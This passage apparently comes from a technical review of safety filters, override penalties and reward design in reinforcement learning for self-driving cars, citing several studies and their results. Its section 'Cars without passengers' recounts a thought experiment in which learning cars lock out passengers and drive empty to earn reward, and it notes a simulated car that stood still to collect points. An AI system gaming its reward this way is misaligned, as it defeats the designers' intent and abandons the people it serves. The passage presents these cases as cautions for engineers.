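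When the policy trained on braking pulled out between two passing cars, it could come up very close behind the first to leave more room for the second. The policy trained on distance kept much further from other vehicles. In light traffic it often waited a little after the filter allowed it to go, but in dense traffic it was more likely to take an opening at once. A simple rule with a larger fixed margin did much worse than the learned policies. This is a reason to put a preference for extra clearance in the reward, where the policy can give it up in heavy traffic, rather than in the filter, where it applies everywhere.

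The weights still need care. Suppose the car can turn now with a smallest distance of 10 metres, which scores 0, or wait for a gap that would allow 30 metres, which scores 2. If the better gap never comes, the car runs out of time and receives a penalty. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the better gap is above one in three with a penalty of 1, or above five in six with a penalty of 10. Isele and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 5 and 10, and warn that large ones can disturb learning. But as long as the filter's predictions hold, a badly chosen weight makes the car drive slowly or inconsiderately and doesn't cause a crash.

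### A penalty for every override

The main design choice is whether to penalize the policy when the filter changes its action. Without such a penalty, the policy can propose full acceleration at every step and rely on the filter to correct it. Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that this need not lower the best achievable return. But it can make the ride rough if the reward has no comfort term, and it leaves the car with a bad policy if the filter fails.

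*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) tested a penalty of this kind for motorway driving. The policy sets the acceleration and the rate of turn, and a safety layer based on barrier functions replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The penalty grows with the size of the correction. If the layer changes the acceleration by half of its maximum, the policy loses 25 points, as many as it earns by getting 5 metres closer to its goal.

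Wang trained one policy without the layer, one with only the layer, and one with both the layer and the penalty, then tested the best version of each. The table gives the share of drives with a collision and the share in which the car reached its goal.

| Traffic | Training | Layer on: collisions / goal reached | Layer off: collisions / goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | No layer | – | 3.1% / 83.4% |
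| Recorded | Layer | 0% / 93.2% | 29.3% / 47.7% |
| Recorded | Layer and penalty | 0% / 88.1% | 4.3% / 90.0% |
| Simulated, reacting | No layer | – | 0.9% / 88.0% |
| Simulated, reacting | Layer | 0% / 68.8% | 4.5% / 35.3% |
| Simulated, reacting | Layer and penalty | 0% / 82.4% | 0.8% / 81.8% |

The reward was otherwise the same for all three policies, including a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. As with Krasowski and colleagues' mask, the policies trained behind the layer never incurred that penalty. The override penalty did apply, and from it the policy learned which commands were dangerous without the car carrying them out. The policy also needed much less correction by the end of training.

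With the layer off, however, this policy was only about as safe as the one trained without a layer, and a collision in 4 percent of drives is far too many. The penalty makes a failure of the layer less dangerous, but the layer is still needed. The penalty's effect on ordinary driving is unclear. With the layer on, it lowered the share of goals reached by 5 percentage points in recorded traffic but raised it by 14 points in simulated traffic. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so chance may explain part of the difference.

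### Override penalties under worst-case checks

An override penalty also trains the policy to adopt the filter's caution. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, studied merging and crossing at intersections where obstacles hide part of the traffic. Their filter assumes that a hidden vehicle is approaching at top speed from the nearest point the car cannot see, and that visible vehicles accelerate towards the intersection. It accepts an action if the car could still stop before the other vehicles' path afterwards, or clear the intersection in time.

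The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for an action the filter rejects, and a rejection ends the training drive. Kamran and colleagues argue that with worst-case checks, such a penalty produces either an extremely cautious policy or a fast one with too many interventions. They cite an earlier result for an aircraft autopilot. A larger penalty for emergency takeovers made it more cautious, while a smaller one led to faster flight with more interruptions. They do not report results for different penalties in their own experiment.

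A short calculation shows how the dilemma can arise. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the car can wait about 10 seconds, or 33 steps, for an opening in which the filter certainly won't intervene. Waiting is worth 0.72. Going now is worth about 1 if the filter doesn't intervene and −1 if it does, so going is better only if the probability of intervention is below 14 percent. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the limit is 2.6 percent, and with a penalty of 0.1 it is 26 percent. Near a blind corner, a worst-case filter may intervene often even when no vehicle is coming, so a policy trained with a large penalty learns to avoid false alarms as well as real danger.

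Kamran and colleagues address this by making the policy's risk aversion adjustable after training. Their network learns the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, and the policy ranks actions by conditional value at risk, which here is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average.

Suppose going now returns 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, while waiting always returns 0.7. Going averages 0.71, so a policy with α at 1 goes. The worst fifth of outcomes for going averages −0.05, so a policy with α at 0.2 waits. The program draws a new α for each training drive, so a single network covers every level of caution.

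The researchers compared this network with a conventional Q-learning policy trained on the same reward and with a rule that always takes the fastest safe action. All policies drove with the filter, and none collided. The table gives the average crossing time in seconds and then an intervention score, which is the sum of the squared emergency jerks per drive. The sensor errors have a standard deviation of up to 2 metres in distance.

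| Policy | Exact sensors, 30% of drivers yield | Noisy sensors, 30% yield | Noisy sensors, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest safe action | 7.7 s / 84 | 7.8 s / 92 | 7.7 s / 103 |
| Conventional | 20.0 s / 11 | 21.4 s / 14 | 21.3 s / 20 |
| Adjustable, fastest α | 9.8 s / 25 | 8.8 s / 43 | 9.9 s / 33 |
| Adjustable, smoothest α | 11.7 s / 10 | 11.1 s / 26 | 12.2 s / 19 |

At its smoothest setting, the adjustable policy crossed 8 to 10 seconds faster than the conventional policy, and its intervention score was 72 to 88 percent lower than the rule's. Its intervention score was also slightly lower than the conventional policy's in two of the three conditions. In the third, with noisy sensors and few yielding drivers, the conventional policy needed fewer interventions.

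The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers tried ten values of α on the test scenes and reported the best for each purpose. It also gives reason to doubt that the penalty alone made the conventional policy cautious. The adjustable policy became faster as α rose towards 1, where it maximises the same average as the conventional policy, yet at its fastest setting it crossed in half the conventional policy's time or less. The learning method must therefore account for part of the difference, as it did in the overtaking experiment by Li, Kooij and Spaan.

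### Blending the policy with the fallback

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, change the way the filter intervenes and leave the reward alone. They argue that abrupt overrides make learning harder. If a filter turns accelerations of 1.5 and 3 m/s² into full braking, both proposals lead to the same result, and the learner can't tell which of them was closer to being safe. An override penalty that grows with the correction, like Wang's, supplies the missing information. Cao and colleagues supply it by mixing the policy's action with that of a safe fallback controller:

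executed action = (1 − w) × policy's action + w × fallback's action

w = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary. The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks, so the fallback has full control at the boundary. The program learns the sharpness p together with the policy. For example, the policy might propose accelerating at 1 m/s² when half of the margin is left and the fallback is full braking at 6 m/s². A sharpness of 1 then gives braking at 1.6 m/s², while a sharpness of 5 still allows acceleration at 0.5 m/s².

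The paper compares blending with a filter that switches fully to the same kind of fallback. Each method was trained five times on four simulated tasks, none of which involves cars.

| Task | Switching: return / violations | Blending: return / violations |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 385 / 0 | 478 / 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose with insulin | −124 / 0 | −131 / 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 18 / 50 | 741 / 0 |
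| Walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground | 1,881 / 0.2 | 2,015 / 0 |

Blending did far better than switching on the quadrotor, slightly worse on the glucose task, and was hardly distinguishable from it on the walking robot, where returns varied by several hundred points between runs. In a separate test, the cart had to stop 10 or 20 centimetres from the point the fallback steered it to. The rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps with switching, while the policy trained with blending kept learning to rely less on the fallback. Driving has a similar conflict between the fallback and the task, because the usual fallback is to stop and the policy has to reach a destination.

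Unlike switching, blending alters actions that are already safe, so it does not meet the conditions of a perfect filter, and Oh and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. Mixing two good actions can also produce a bad one. For example, a mixture of merging ahead of another car and braking to fall in behind it can leave the vehicle driving alongside that car. Cao and colleagues' method also needs a model of the system and a fallback that has been proven safe, and they acknowledge that moving obstacles may require changes to the filter while the system is running. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works in traffic.

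### Safety in both places

Many filters check only some of the car's decisions, which is a good reason to keep a safety term as well. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, use both a filter and a safety term for a simulated 44-tonne truck on a three-lane motorway. The policy chooses a desired speed, a time gap of one, two or three seconds to the vehicle ahead, and lane changes. A mask removes lane changes that would leave too small a gap ahead or behind during the four-second manoeuvre. It does not restrict the choice of speed or time gap, although a separate car-following controller carries out those choices.

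The reward is in euros and has three parts, whose relative weights the user can change without retraining:

- Completing the 3-kilometre trip earns 4.41, and a collision costs 1,000.
- The driver costs 50 an hour.
- Electricity costs 0.50 per kilowatt-hour.

The collision penalty is the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays, so it leaves out most of the harm to other people. If all terms in the reward had equal weight, a driving habit that saved one euro per trip would increase the total reward even if it caused almost one extra crash per 1,000 trips. A penalty of this size would be a poor safeguard on its own.

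The rest of the reward worked as intended. On an empty road, the best calculated constant speed was 24 m/s, at a total cost of 3.68 euros, and the best learned policy cost 3.74 euros. In medium traffic, Pathare and colleagues found fewer policies that avoided collisions at a competitive cost when they trained the system without the mask than with it, and the policies that usually completed the trip were more expensive. The mask therefore improved both safety and the choice of efficient policies.

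The evidence for safety is weak, because the researchers tested each policy in only five drives and left out those that collided. A policy that crashes in one drive out of ten has a 59 percent chance of completing five drives without a crash. The researchers also did not test the mask without the collision penalty, so the experiment supports adding a mask to a penalty but does not show how much the penalty contributes.

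### Cars without passengers

A filter cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong outcome if safe actions can lead to it. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A company puts millions of self-driving cars on the road and lets them continue learning. Their reward subtracts points for accidents, for driving below the legal speed and for jerk, and the weights are well balanced. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive along the motorway at exactly the legal speed.

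This behaviour earns a high reward because carrying passengers lowers the reward under such terms. If a car in a city with a limit of 14 m/s stands still for a tenth of the time to let people in and out, its average speed is at least 1.4 m/s below the limit. An empty car on a motorway doesn't make these stops and rarely has to brake, and a collision filter would accept all its actions.

An obvious repair is to reward the car for taking passengers to their destinations, and Knox and colleagues' check for missing outcomes would probably reveal this gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a sufficiently powerful learner will find another gap, however many terms the designer adds. The story is invented and depends on the cars learning among real people, whose behaviour they can change. A policy trained in a simulator that doesn't model passengers getting out would never learn this trick.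 The paper recommends training the policy only in a simulator and checking it before release, which people can do in a reasonable time if they can recognise a bad outcome when they see one.

Milder versions, such as the stationary car that collected points for being in little danger, have already occurred in simulators. Engineers who install a filter therefore still have to watch which safe actions the policy chooses.

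### Choosing a design by what engineers know about the boundary

When engineers can compute the boundary of the safe set reliably, as they often can for the distance to the car in front, a filter should enforce it and the reward should rank the safe actions. A collision penalty is then harmless, but the policy learns little from it. A graded penalty for closeness belongs in the reward only if passengers or other drivers would prefer the extra clearance. An override penalty is worth adding if the filter's corrections are rough or if the car might have to drive without the filter. Wang's version, which grows with the size of the correction, is a sensible starting point. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that blending is an alternative for quadrotors and other machines with a good model and a proven fallback.

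When the boundary of the safe action space is uncertain, the filter needs a margin and the reward should still penalise danger. Isele and colleagues' filter has only a probabilistic guarantee. In their example, which assumes that other drivers also try to avoid a collision, the probability that a vehicle leaves its predicted region is at most about 0.9 percent, or 3.5 percent for at least one of four vehicles. The real risk may be much lower, but a driving policy still needs some experience of danger in simulation for the cases in which the filter is wrong. Many of the filter's overrides will be false alarms, so engineers should be careful about penalising them. They should test several sizes of penalty, or a policy with adjustable caution like Kamran and colleagues', and measure collisions with the filter on and off.

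If engineers cannot compute a useful boundary between safe and unsafe actions, safety has to come from the objective, through a collision penalty, a cost limit or a learned estimate of risk, and from training on many dangerous scenes. They can then report a measured crash rate but cannot guarantee that the car will never crash. They can often still filter out some unsafe actions, as the truck's mask does for lane changes, and they can at first restrict the car to roads and speeds where they can compute a boundary.
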